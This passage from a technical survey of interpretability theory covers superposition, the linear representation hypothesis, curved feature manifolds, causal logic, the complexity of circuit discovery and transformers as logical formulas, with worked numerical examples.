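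Adler and colleagues tested the limit with formulas whose clauses each join four of 32 inputs. A neuron helps to detect a clause if it has positive weights on all four of the clause's inputs. With j neurons, about half push towards "true", and about half of the weights on those are positive, which gives 8j positive weights. Each code entry uses four of them, so k clauses can have about 2j ÷ k entries each. Errors began when clauses had fewer than about 1.5 to 2 entries each, which is when the number of clauses reached the number of neurons. They therefore write that they don't assume superposition, "nor do we really achieve it". Networks trained on clauses of two inputs handled many more clauses, but most of these networks have a single output and never have to report which clause was true, which the theory requires.

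Training can also produce a solution that shares neurons but differs from the theorists' designs. *Compressed Computation* describes networks trained to compute the AND of every pair of 100 inputs, typically with 1,000 neurons and three inputs present at once. Every neuron read every input with one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons fall into four groups according to the signs of their two weights. Adding the outputs of two groups and subtracting those of the other two gives the AND, much as in a layer with random weights. The network shared neurons even when there were enough for each pair to have its own. With ten or more inputs present, it began to fail at the task, especially with 100 neurons or fewer, and sometimes just output about 0.4 times the sum of the two inputs.

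### From possible to learned

Theorems like those in the previous section prove that suitable weights exist, but training has to reach them by small steps that reduce an average error on some data. The experiments above gave different results when the penalty or the number of active inputs changed. The theorems also require small errors on every input, or nearly every one, and training may not favour weights that achieve this.

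*Neural Networks learn Bloom Filters* (Gibson, 2026) studies a small network that receives a handful of words from a vocabulary much larger than its width and has to assign them equal probability. The network learned to give each word a random code and to mark every neuron that any of the given words uses. A word then gets a high probability if all the neurons in its code are marked. This is a Bloom filter, which never misses a word that is there but occasionally accepts one that isn't, when other words happen to cover its code. The network is therefore almost exactly right most of the time and clearly wrong on rare occasions, whereas most constructions have a small error all the time. Gibson regards the explanation as partial and says there is no evidence that language models do this.

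Trained networks can also use fewer parameters than constructed ones. Hazy Research's *MLPs are Hebbian Memories* (2026) constructs networks that store F facts using on the order of F log F parameters, the same growth as in Adler and Shavit's count, but trained networks still do better by a factor of 6 to 10. A construction therefore doesn't set an upper limit on what training can achieve.

The evidence from language models is less direct. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim have also disturbed the activations of large language models and found signs of error correction specific to individual features. This is consistent with computation in superposition, but a network could have other reasons to suppress noise. In the toy models, researchers chose the 100 functions themselves, so they could compare that number with the 50 neurons. Nobody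 has such a list for a language model, and the lower bound cannot provide one, because it only limits how many functions a network can compute.

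## What shape do features take inside a network?

Most of the packing results assume that features are directions. This is the linear representation hypothesis, which Elhage and colleagues popularized in 2022. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) counted five papers that used the phrase by the end of 2022 and 612 by December 2025. The phrase does not have the same meaning in all of these papers.

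### What "linear" can mean

The linear representation hypothesis is ambiguous about how many features it covers. The strong version holds that all of a network's features are directions, so a single counterexample refutes it. The weak version holds that only some are, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues therefore propose that researchers name the model, layer, feature and data in every such claim. They should also state whether the layer merely contains the feature in linear form or whether later layers use it.

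The success of a linear probe can depend on how the feature is defined. In one experiment, researchers trained a small language model on records of Othello games, then used linear probes to read the board from its activations. Probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62–75% of the time, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move were right 99% of the time. A disc's colour is an XOR of whether it belongs to the player about to move and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can compute an XOR.

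It is also ambiguous what the direction is supposed to do. In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch distinguish three claims about concepts with two opposite values, such as male and female, and pairs of words that differ only in that concept, such as "king" and "queen".

- **Subspace:** the differences between the words in each pair ("queen" minus "king", "woman" minus "man") share a direction. The vectors come from the model's output layer, which scores each possible next word by taking the dot product of its vector with the activation, so this direction changes which word comes out.
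- **Measurement:** a linear probe can read the concept off the activation.
- **Intervention:** activation steering with some vector changes the concept in the output.

The direction that represents a feature can differ from the direction that best reads it. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, illustrate this with the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose a text about a cat adds (1, 0) to the activation and a happy text adds (1, 1). These are the features' representation directions, and they are 45 degrees apart. If we read "cat" along its own direction, happy texts interfere. A probe pointing along (1, −1) reads "cat" without this interference.

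| Features present | Activation | Reading along (1, 0) | Reading along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Happy | (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Cat and happy | (2, 1) | 2 | 1 |

The probe for "cat", (1, −1), works because it is perpendicular to the representation of "happy". But it is a bad steering vector. The probe for "happy" is (0, 1), so adding (1, −1) to an activation would make the text both more about cats and less happy. To add only "cat", we have to add its representation, (1, 0).

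### An inner product that unites them

Lengths and angles depend on an inner product, a rule that turns two vectors into a number. The dot product is the usual one, but there are others. For vectors u and v in the plane, take

⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ − u₁v₂ − u₂v₁ + 2u₂v₂.

For "cat" and "happy" this gives 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0, so the two representation directions are perpendicular. Each also has length 1. If u is (1, 0), the formula reduces to v₁ − v₂, which is what the probe for "cat" computes. With this inner product, we can use the same vector to read the feature and to add it.

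Park, Choe and Veitch look for an inner product of this kind for a whole language model. Two concepts are causally separable if each can vary without the other. Gender and language are an example, since "king" can become "queen", "roi" or "reine". A causal inner product makes causally separable concepts perpendicular, and Park and colleagues prove that it unites the three claims. In the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, they found directions for gender, for translation from English to French and for the step from a country to its capital, but not for the relation between a part and its whole. The directions of separable concepts were perpendicular, as the theory predicts.

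That agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because we could make "cat" and "happy", or any other set of linearly independent directions, perpendicular by choosing the right formula. Golechha and Nandi pointed out that even random concepts are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Golechha and colleagues later found that whitening, which stretches a space until the data spread equally in every direction, also makes random vectors nearly perpendicular.

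### Categories and hierarchies

The account based on pairs leaves out features without an opposite, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge that Anthropic found in its model Claude 3 Sonnet. Park and colleagues extended it in 2025 to categories and their subcategories. Suppose "animal" is (1, 0), "mammal" is (1, 1) and "bird" is (1, −1). Moving from "mammal" to "bird" changes only the second coordinate, because the first stands for being an animal. They predict that the difference between a category and its subcategory, such as "animal" and "mammal", is perpendicular to the vector for the broader category. A category with several members forms a polytope, a flat-sided shape such as a triangle or a tetrahedron, with a corner for each member.

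They confirmed that the cosine (1 for parallel vectors, 0 for perpendicular ones) between "mammal" minus "animal" and "animal" was close to 0. The cosine is far from 0 when a random vector r replaces "animal", but this contrast would appear whether or not the model had learned anything about hierarchies, as Lee and colleagues explain in their account of this criticism. In high dimensions, "mammal" and r are nearly perpendicular, so the dot product of "mammal" minus r with r is about −|r|². If "mammal" and r are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71.

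Both theories also apply only to the last layer, because they rely on the step that compares an activation with the vectors of possible next words. But experiments usually find the clearest linear features in the middle layers. In one 28-layer model, probes and steering worked best at layer 15. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch as an open problem.

### Storing features and reading them

Since a feature can have separate directions for storage and for reading, we can ask how many features a layer can store linearly and how many it can also give back linearly. Garg and colleagues assume that a layer has d neurons and that there are m possible features, of which at most k are present in any one input. Feature i has a strength zᵢ between −1 and 1 and a representation direction aᵢ, and the activation is the sum

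z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

If the decoder may be nonlinear, about k log(m/k) neurons are enough. This is a known result from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that dates from 2006. Among all the lists of strengths that would produce the activation, the decoder picks the one whose absolute values have the smallest sum.

A single neuron in the next layer cannot run such a search, so Garg and colleagues require each feature to have a probe bᵢ whose dot product with the activation is within ε of zᵢ for every permitted input. They prove that about k² log m neurons are enough, and that at least about (k² ÷ log k) × log(m/k) are necessary. The table gives these formulas for a million features but omits constant factors, so it shows only how the requirements grow.

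| Features present at once (k) | Nonlinear decoding, k log(m/k) | Linear reading, lower bound | Linear reading, upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61 | 190 | 345 |
| 10 | 115 | 500 | 1,382 |
| 20 | 216 | 1,445 | 5,526 |
| 40 | 405 | 4,392 | 22,105 |

When k goes from 5 to 40, the nonlinear requirement grows about sevenfold and the linear one between 23-fold and 64-fold. In all cases, the number of features, m, appears only inside a logarithm, so for a fixed k it can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

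The k² comes from the worst case, in which the interference from all the other features present has the same sign. To keep the total below ε, each contribution must stay below ε/k. Random directions in d dimensions have dot products of about 1/√d, so d must grow with k². In the results from *The Ball and the Box*, described in the previous section, d grows only with k log m because they allow failures on rare inputs, and random interference partly cancels.

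With the constants from the upper-bound proof and an allowed error of 0.5, the guarantee requires about 22,000 neurons for a million features if ten are present at once. For a layer of 2,048 neurons, as in the small language model Llama 3.2 1B, it holds only if at most three are present at once. Fewer neurons may be enough, because these constants are not the best possible and a network may tolerate rare failures.

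### Why fewer neurons cannot work

The proof of the lower bound uses a square table whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the probe bᵢ and the representation aⱼ. The diagonal entries must be close to 1, and the others measure interference. Because the vectors have d coordinates, the rank of the table (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A 2003 result by Noga Alon shows that a table with ones on the diagonal and only small numbers elsewhere must have a high rank. Therefore, if d is too small, some off-diagonal entry must be large.

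One such entry is not a contradiction, because a probe can still work when a single feature interferes slightly more than ε/k, so Garg and colleagues need a probe with many interfering features. They apply Alon's result to every sufficiently large group of features and conclude that each group contains an interfering pair. Turán's theorem, a classic result in graph theory, then gives a minimum number of interfering pairs.

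Suppose there are 1,000 features and every ten of them contain an interfering pair. Then there are at least 49,500 interfering pairs, an average of at least 49.5 for each of the 1,000 probes. Some probe gets interference from at least 50 features, and the interference from at least 25 of these has the same sign. If k is 25, an input may switch on exactly 25 of those features, each contributing more than ε/25. The total exceeds ε, which contradicts the assumption that the probe works.

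Garg and colleagues extend the argument to features that are either present or absent. Each probe's output only has to be above some threshold when its feature is present and below it otherwise. The same lower bound holds, so adding a constant and a ReLU to each probe doesn't help much.

### Features that share nearly the same direction

Researchers often assume that unrelated features must have nearly perpendicular directions. The table of interference contains no such requirement, because it compares each feature's probe with the other features' representations and never compares two representations. Take two features in four dimensions:

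| | Representation | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 | (1, 0, 3, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 3) |
| Feature 2 | (0, 1, 3, 0) | (0, 1, 0, 3) |

Each probe gives exactly 1 on its own feature and 0 on the other. The two representations are only 26 degrees apart, and so are the two probes, but each feature's probe and representation are 84 degrees apart. The representations are similar because they have the same third coordinate, which causes no interference because both probes give it zero weight.

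Garg and colleagues prove that this works for exponentially many features, with angles as extreme as one likes. They also show that it can't happen if all representations and probes have length close to 1 and the error is small. Under those conditions, each feature's representation and probe must point in nearly the same direction, and different features must be nearly perpendicular. The vectors in the example have length 3.2.

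This account helps to settle a dispute about sparse autoencoders, which use one set of weights to detect a feature and another to rebuild the activation from it. The two often point in different directions, and researchers have disagreed about which is the feature's true direction. Neither is more genuine, because the detecting weights are the probe and the rebuilding weights are the representation. The account also implies that a small angle between two features' representations does not prove that the features interfere with each other.

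### A family of hypotheses

Whether such angles mean anything depends on which descriptions of a network we treat as equivalent. In September 2026, Yao, Li and Liu argued in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that researchers usually leave this choice unstated, so the linear representation hypothesis is a family of different claims.

Suppose we double the first coordinate of every activation in the example with the cat. "Cat" moves from (1, 0) to (2, 0) and "happy" from (1, 1) to (2, 1). The angle between them falls from 45 to 27 degrees, but the activations still contain the same information, and adjusted probes can read both features perfectly. The probe for "cat" has to halve its first coordinate, going from (1, −1) to (0.5, −1), to keep reading 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". Doubling that coordinate instead would give readings of 4 and 3. In general, if a reversible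 matrix A changes the activations, a representation direction v becomes Av, while a probe w becomes (A⁻¹)ᵀw.

Both vectors have the same number of entries, so researchers often compare them or use one in place of the other. Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into representation directions respects all reversible linear changes, except the useless one that sends every probe to zero. An inner product supplies a rule, but that rule respects only the changes that preserve the inner product.

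Mathematicians call a set of reversible transformations that one can combine and undo a group, and they describe how its members move the points of a space as a group action. Yao and colleagues ask researchers to state the group as part of the hypothesis. A larger group leaves fewer facts about the representation, as these common choices show:

| Changes that count as mere redescription | What remains a fact about the feature directions |
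|---|---|
| Rotations, reflections and shifts | Lengths and angles |
| The same, plus rescaling everything equally | Angles, but not lengths |
| Any reversible linear map, plus shifts | Which features a linear probe can read, but not angles or lengths |

Researchers can't always choose the smallest group, because some changes leave the network's behaviour unchanged. An attention layer compares a query vector with a key vector by taking their dot product. We can double the first coordinate of every query and halve that of every key without changing any of these products. But this moves keys at (1, 0) and (1, 1) to (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1), which increases the angle between them from 45 to 63 degrees. The angle depends on how the network is written down, not on what it computes. KeyDiff, a method for saving memory in long texts, uses such angles to choose which keys to discard, so it could discard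 different words in two networks that behave identically. Yao and colleagues don't dispute that KeyDiff works, but they do dispute that these angles can explain why.

This objection applies to keys and queries but not to the residual stream, the main activation that passes from one layer to the next, where most research on feature directions takes place. A critic can also reply that a trained network is one particular object, whose angles are as real as its weights. Yao and colleagues accept this, but say that anyone drawing a more general conclusion must show that the angles are stable across training runs.

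Their examples include a well-known 2024 study by Arditi and colleagues, which concluded that a single direction controls whether a chatbot refuses a request. In one experiment, Arditi and colleagues added a vector to the activations, so its length mattered. In another, they deleted everything along the vector's direction, which doesn't depend on its length. Both experiments worked, but strictly, the first supports a claim about a vector and the second a claim about a direction. The disagreement over the causal inner product is similar because it is about which inner product defines "perpendicular".

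### Circles and other curves

A linear feature can have more than one dimension. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues found that the middle layers of GPT-2 Small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week and the months of the year as circles. They looked for such features by clustering the directions that sparse autoencoders had learned. Yao and colleagues cite the circles as a case where a model computes with a two-dimensional structure and no single direction is enough.

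Suppose a model places the months 30 degrees apart on a circle of radius 1. A probe pointing at January reads 1 for January, 0.87 for December and February, and −1 for July, so a threshold of 0.9 picks out January. Probes for the other months work the same way. But no single direction puts the months in calendar order, because December would have to be farthest from January along that direction, and the two are neighbors on the circle. The circle also makes it easy to add a fixed number of months. Adding four, for example, is a 120-degree rotation, which is a linear map.

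Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, gives a general definition. A concept is a space of possible values, such as a line for time or a circle for months. A representation manifold is the curve or surface that results when a continuous function φ assigns a different point in activation space to each value. The activation is then a sum,

φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + everything else,

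where each concept contributes one point from its own curve. This keeps the additive part of the linear hypothesis and drops the assumption that each contribution lies on a straight line. For the circle, φ(month) is cos(angle) times one direction plus sin(angle) times another, so the cosine and the sine of the angle are ordinary linear features. More generally, the shape of the curve determines which functions of the concept a linear probe can read.

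Modell's method, the Manifold Probe, uses this connection in reverse. An ordinary probe has a fixed target, such as a song's release year. The Manifold Probe also searches over smooth functions of the year and keeps the ones that a weighted sum of the activations predicts best. It then finds the direction along which the model encodes each function, and the functions and directions together give the curve.

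Modell applied it to Llama 2-7b with the names of 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States, fitting the probe on half of each set. After a rotation that makes the features easier to interpret, the first set produced features for individual decades, and the second produced features for many of the states. The separation is only approximate. On held-out examples, the decade features had R² values between 0.34 and 0.44, where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

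He then tested whether the model uses the curve. For each of 1,400 works, he added the point for a target year to the activation and checked whether the model completed a sentence about the release date with a year within two years of the target. This shifted the answers towards the target at many layers, but had no effect from layer 20 onwards. The curve therefore influences the model's answers as well as being detectable by a probe, though the effect varied a good deal with the layer and the target year.

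In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2025), Gurnee and colleagues had already studied curves of this sort in a counting task. They divided the range of values into steps and trained a linear classifier for each step. Together the classifiers trace the curve, each covering a short stretch of it.

### A curve for what the model expects

Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, used the same idea where they knew the right answer in advance. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution with a chosen mean and standard deviation. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely matched that distribution. They call this learned distribution the model's belief.

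They varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50 with the standard deviation fixed at 100, then varied the standard deviation with the mean fixed at 500. The activations for each series formed a smooth, strongly curved line. Linear classifiers distinguished the nine means with an accuracy of 0.87 at the first layer and 0.99 at the last. Classifiers for neighbouring means were so similar that a mix of those for 300 and 400 closely approximated the one for 350. But a classifier trained to separate 300 from 350 worked progressively less well on pairs of means farther along the curve.

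The curvature matters most when researchers try to steer a model. On the circle of months, the straight-line midpoint between January and July is the centre, which isn't a month. Sarfati and colleagues found a similar problem when they tried to move the model from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. Going halfway along the straight line from the activations for 300 to those for 700 produced a mean of 500, but the distribution became far too wide. Moving along the curve shifted the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

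They conclude that purely linear accounts are often inadequate. But their own classifier results show that this depends on the purpose, since linear reading worked at every layer and linear steering did not. The experiment used lists of numbers in a small model, and they acknowledge that such continuous quantities are harder to find in ordinary language.

There is some evidence that steering fails for similar reasons elsewhere. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with single directions on 36 sets of questions about its behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the training examples gave similar directions and when examples of the behaviour and its opposite separated clearly along the steering direction. Braun suggests that the less reliably steered behaviours are not linear enough for one direction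 to capture, but the evidence is correlational and does not establish what shape they have.

### Circles from ordinary directions

A circle can also appear when a network stores twelve separate features, one for each month, and does no arithmetic with them. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) showed this in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, using a network whose features they knew exactly. They recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each of a set of Wikipedia passages, then trained the network to compress these lists into far fewer numbers, typically 200 to 1,000, and rebuild them with a ReLU. By design, the network gave each word its own direction.

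The months nevertheless formed a circle in calendar order, because January appears in the same passages as December and February more often than with August. When a network has to compress correlated features, it can save space by giving similar directions to those that occur together. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear together and share a single dimension, each with a length of 1/√2, or about 0.71. The reading for either word is then 0.5 from the word itself plus 0.5 from the other, for a total of 1. Interference makes the readings correct here, whereas it distorted them in the triangle of features.

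The network benefited from this on real text. It could not rebuild the word "Beatles" from that word alone, but it could do so fairly well when related words were also present, and context improved the result in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". Sharing directions also keeps the weights small. To give 10,000 words a direction of length 1 each, a network needs squared weights that add up to 10,000. For a solution that exploits correlations in 1,000 dimensions, the sum is only 1,000. Language models are commonly trained with a penalty on large weights, which favours the solution that exploits correlations.

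Prieto and colleagues checked that the months were still ordinary linear features by training a decoder without a ReLU to recover each month. The decoder reached an R² of 0.98. In a version with 800 dimensions, however, 4,073 words needed the nonlinear decoder, while linear decoding worked for the 522 most frequent words.

The shape also depended on how many dimensions the network had. In a test with twelve artificial features whose correlations ran in a circle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions. With six to ten dimensions it used pairs of opposite directions, and with twelve it gave each feature its own direction, perpendicular to the others. In the network trained on Wikipedia, the months stopped forming a circle as the number of dimensions grew, while the Roman numerals from I to X stayed in order up to a higher number of dimensions.

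### Telling the two accounts apart

Correlations cannot explain every circle. Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on modular addition and on a task about the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, using data in which every pair of numbers or cities appeared together equally often. The modular addition network still formed a circle, and the city network formed a map of the United States. They call the features behind these shapes value-coding, because the network computes with the quantities they encode, such as a coordinate or the sine of an angle. Features for individual words are presence-coding, because each indicates only whether the word is present.

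They confirmed the difference by deleting parts of the activations. When they kept only the dimensions that encoded the coordinates or angles and replaced the rest with averages, both networks still worked, even though the replaced dimensions made up more than 90% of the total. When they removed only the coordinates or angles, both networks failed.

| | Intact network | Only the coordinates or angles kept | Only the coordinates or angles removed |
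|---|---|---|---|
| City positions | 97.9% | 93.2% | 22.4% |
| Modular addition | 100% | 94.0% | 3.1% |

One could test the two accounts for months by training two copies of a network on different data. For the first copy, months would appear together in calendar order, but no text would require calculating with dates. For the second, the months in each passage would be random, but the network would also have to answer questions such as which month comes four months after November. If correlations produce the circle, it should appear only in the first network and fade as the layer gets wider. If the network builds the circle to calculate, it should appear only in the second.

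In an existing language model, researchers could instead repeat the deletion test while the model answers questions about dates. They could also rotate an activation 30 degrees in the plane of the circle and check whether the answer moves by exactly one month. A positive result would show that later layers use the circle, but not why it formed, because a model could get the circle from the statistics of its training text and then learn to calculate with it. Prieto and colleagues leave it to future work to determine whether a circle in a realistic model came from those statistics or from the calculation.

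## Which mathematics do these theories use, and where does logic enter?

Most of the proofs described so far use mathematics that students learn before they start a doctorate. The table lists the main tools behind each result and when students of mathematics or computer science usually learn them.

| Result | Main tools | Usual stage |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of causal abstraction; intervention algebras | Composition of functions, simple algebraic laws | First courses in proof and algebra |
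| Matching almost any algorithm with a nonlinear map | Countable and uncountable sets, continuity | Second-year analysis |
| Storing features and computing ANDs in superposition | Probability bounds, logical circuits | Late undergraduate |
| Minimum number of neurons for a list of tasks | Counting, information theory | Late undergraduate |
| Limits on reading features linearly | Rank of a matrix, theorems of Turán and Alon | First-year linear algebra, then graduate combinatorics |
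| Angles between features, and when they mean anything | Inner products, groups and their actions | Second or third year |
| Curved features | Continuous functions, curves | Second year |
| Networks that learn to multiply in a group | Representation theory | Late undergraduate or early graduate |
| Difficulty of finding a circuit | Reductions between problems | Third-year computer science |
| Transformers as logical formulas | Automata, temporal logic | Third-year computer science, then graduate logic |
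| Complete axioms for causal claims | Completeness proofs, polynomial inequalities | Graduate logic and geometry |

These theories use less differential geometry than a reader might expect from the word "manifold". The definition of a representation manifold requires only a continuous function, and the experiments on curved features mostly use linear probes and classifiers.

Proofs can be hard to get right even when the tools are familiar. The first calculations for packing whole circuits into one network involve little more than sums of small errors, but Linsefors and Bushnaq had to correct them.

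### A formal language for causal claims

To study reasoning about a subject, a logician chooses a formal language for it, defines when its sentences are true, and looks for axioms from which every valid sentence follows. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) does this for causal claims, using three languages of increasing strength. The language of association can express only the probabilities of what happens when nobody interferes. The language of intervention adds sentences such as [X = 1] Y = 1, meaning that Y would be 1 if we set X to 1. The language of counterfactuals can combine several such sentences about the same case, for instance that a patient would recover with a drug and would not recover without it.

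Suppose one model sets X by a fair coin flip and makes Y a copy of X, while another sets Y by the flip and makes X a copy of Y. X and Y are always equal, so every sentence about association has the same truth value in both models. But if we set X to 1, Y must be 1 in the first model, while in the second it still has an even chance of being 1. Probes only observe the network, so they can't distinguish such cases either.

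Interventions also leave some questions unanswered. Suppose there are three equally common types of patient, and a coin toss decides who gets a drug. The table shows two worlds that differ in which patients recover.

| Type of patient | World 1, no drug | World 1, drug | World 2, no drug | World 2, drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | ill | recovers | recovers | recovers |
| B | recovers | ill | recovers | ill |
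| C | recovers | ill | ill | ill |

In both worlds, two thirds of patients recover without the drug and one third recover with it, so no trial can distinguish them. But the drug cures type A patients in World 1 and nobody in World 2. An interpretability researcher can answer counterfactual questions directly because she can run a network on the same input with and without an intervention, whereas a doctor can't both give and withhold the drug in the same case.

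For each language, Ibeling and Icard gave a system of axioms and proved it complete, meaning that one can derive every valid sentence from it. They also proved that a computer can decide whether a sentence is valid using memory that grows only polynomially with the sentence's length. The proofs use semialgebraic geometry, the study of sets defined by polynomial inequalities, because every sentence can be written as comparisons between polynomials in probabilities. For example, "when X is 1, Y is 1 at least half the time" becomes 2 × P(X = 1 and Y = 1) ≥ P(X = 1).

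*Comparing Causal Frameworks* (Ibeling and Icard, 2023) examines three rules about single cases. An algorithm that computes S = x + y and then adds z, run on the input (1, 2, 3), illustrates the first two. Effectiveness means that setting S to 9 makes S equal to 9. Composition means that setting a variable to the value it already has changes nothing, so setting S to 3 leaves the output at 6. Reversibility means that if setting A to a makes B equal to b, and setting B to b makes A equal to a, then A equals a when neither is set. It would fail for two components that copy each other and rest at 0, since setting either to 1 would make the other 1.

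Composition can fail when the variables are too coarse. Suppose a healthy person's total cholesterol is 200. A diet that keeps it at 200 but replaces HDL with LDL could still make her ill. Ibeling and Icard proved that every set of experimental outcomes, even one that violates composition or reversibility, is a constructive abstraction of a set that obeys both. A violation could therefore always be due to details that the variables leave out.

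Interpretability researchers already test composition when they use causal scrubbing, though they don't call it that. If the output changes after a swap that keeps the proposed variable S at the same value, S leaves out something that later layers use.

These are results in logic itself. *On Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning with Summation Operators* (2024) cites related papers by Ibeling, Icard and others in *The Review of Symbolic Logic* and *Annals of Pure and Applied Logic*. But a researcher can run swaps on a language model without knowing the completeness theorem, and none of the experiments described so far depended on it.

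### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Complexity theory grew out of mathematical logic and studies how much time or memory a problem requires. *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham, 2025) applies it to the search for circuits. The basic problem is to decide, given a network, an input and a number u, whether some set of at most u neurons gives the network's output on that input when we delete all the others.

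They proved that this problem is NP-complete. For such problems, anyone can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that quickly finds one in every case. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would give a fast method for all of them.

The proof shows that someone who could always find small circuits quickly could also find cliques quickly. A clique is a group of people who all know one another, and deciding whether a large social network contains a clique of a given size is a well-known hard problem. Suppose there are four people, A, B, C and D, and the pairs who know each other are A–B, B–C, A–C and C–D. To look for a clique of three, we build this network:

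- One input neuron switches on a neuron for each person.
- Each pair who know each other has a neuron that computes ReLU(first person + second person − 1). This is the AND gate from the sections on superposition, so it is 1 only if both people's neurons are present.
- One output neuron gives 1 if at least three of the pair neurons are on.

The whole network has ten neurons and outputs 1. We ask for a circuit of at most eight neurons. It must contain the input, the output and at least three pair neurons, which leaves at most three neurons for people. Three people can form three pairs only if they all know one another, so the only such circuit uses A, B and C. A circuit with the pairs B–C, A–C and C–D would involve all four people and so need nine neurons. For a clique of k people in a network of any size, the limit becomes k(k − 1)/2 + k + 2 neurons.

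This network has four layers regardless of the number of people, so the problem stays hard for shallow networks. Restricting the search to small circuits doesn't help either. A network with 10,000 neurons has about 2.7 × 10³³ sets of ten neurons, and Adolfi and colleagues proved that, under a standard conjecture, no method can confine the exponential growth in running time to the size of the circuit. They also ruled out several kinds of approximate solution.

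Finding a circuit that matches the network on every input is probably harder still. One run is enough to check a proposed circuit on a single input, but a network with 100 yes-or-no input variables has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible inputs. The all-inputs problem is complete for the class Σ₂ᵖ, which most complexity theorists believe to be larger than NP. Adolfi and colleagues think this difference in difficulty partly explains why circuits can seem faithful on one dataset and then fail on other inputs. Researchers can translate the single-input problem into a form that existing programs for NP-complete problems often solve well, but they can't do this for the all-inputs problem.

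Counting circuits is also hard, so the complete counts that Méloux and colleagues made for tiny networks are unlikely to be feasible for a language model.

Finding the smallest circuit is harder than finding any circuit that reproduces the output and contains at least one neuron known to be essential to it, which can be done quickly. One way is to delete neurons in a fixed order until the output changes. The neurons left just before the change form such a circuit, and the next neuron in the order is the essential one. If deleting every neuron changes the output, we can find a point where it changes by binary search, which takes about 14 runs for 10,000 neurons. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when the effect is small, succeeds when it does because it finds circuits of this kind.

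All these results describe the worst case for networks without attention layers. Trained networks might be easier to analyze. For instance, if a network contains many redundant circuits, a search is more likely to find one, although each is then a competing explanation. Adolfi and colleagues think the experiments so far count against trained networks being easier. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) continues this work toward automated circuit discovery with provable guarantees.

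### Transformers as logical formulas

Neural networks and classical logic match most closely in the study of formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings, such as all strings of a's and b's that end in b. *Masked Hard-Attention Transformers Recognize Exactly the Star-Free Languages* (Yang, Chiang and Angluin, 2023) determines exactly which languages one kind of transformer can recognise. In these transformers, each position attends to a single other position instead of a weighted mixture of many, and a mask restricts it to positions on one side. The network accepts or rejects a string according to its output at the last position.

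They proved that these networks recognise exactly the languages that one can define in linear temporal logic. This logic has the usual "and", "or" and "not", plus operators for order, such as "since". The statement "b since #" is true at a position if there is an earlier # and every letter between that # and the position is b. Consider the formula

the current letter is #, and b since #.

The table evaluates it on two strings.

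| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters of the string a#bb# | a | # | b | b | # |
| "b since #" | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Whole formula | no | no | no | no | **yes** |
| Letters of the string a#ba# | a | # | b | a | # |
| "b since #" | no | no | yes | yes | no |
| Whole formula | no | no | no | no | **no** |

The formula accepts a string when it holds at the last position, so it accepts a#bb# and rejects a#ba#. A single attention layer can compute "b since #". Each position attends to the nearest earlier letter that isn't b and copies whether that letter is #. Position 5 attends to the # at position 2 in a#bb#, and to the a at position 4 in a#ba#. Ordinary neurons then combine the result with whether the current letter is #.

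If one "since" appears inside another, the network needs another attention layer. By a 2000 theorem about temporal logic, deeper nesting always makes more languages definable. Yang and colleagues used this theorem to prove that adding attention layers always lets these transformers recognise more languages.

Such networks can't check whether a string of a's has even length, because the set of even-length strings of a's isn't a star-free language. (A star-free language can be built from single letters using concatenation, union and complement, without the "star" operation for unlimited repetition.) The networks can make this check if they also receive a signal that alternates between odd and even positions. If each position may attend to itself, as in standard transformers, the networks can no longer distinguish a letter from the same letter repeated.

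The direction from networks to formulas is the interesting one for interpretability. Whatever weights training gives such a network, some logical formula accepts exactly the same strings. The formula may be far too long to read, though, and Yang and colleagues note that their results do not apply to the softmax attention in ordinary language models. They hope the results show what a theorem about softmax attention might look like.

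### What category theory adds

In category theory, one can treat each causal model as an object and each abstraction as an arrow from one model to another. Arrows have to compose. If a short algorithm A abstracts a longer algorithm B, and B abstracts the network N, then A should abstract N. With exact abstraction, this takes only two substitutions in the definition from the section on causal abstraction, provided that each intervention has a translation:

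τ₂(τ₁(Solve(N with i))) = τ₂(Solve(B with ω₁(i))) = Solve(A with ω₂(ω₁(i))).

The first equality holds because B abstracts N, and the second because A abstracts B. Nobody needs category theory to prove this.

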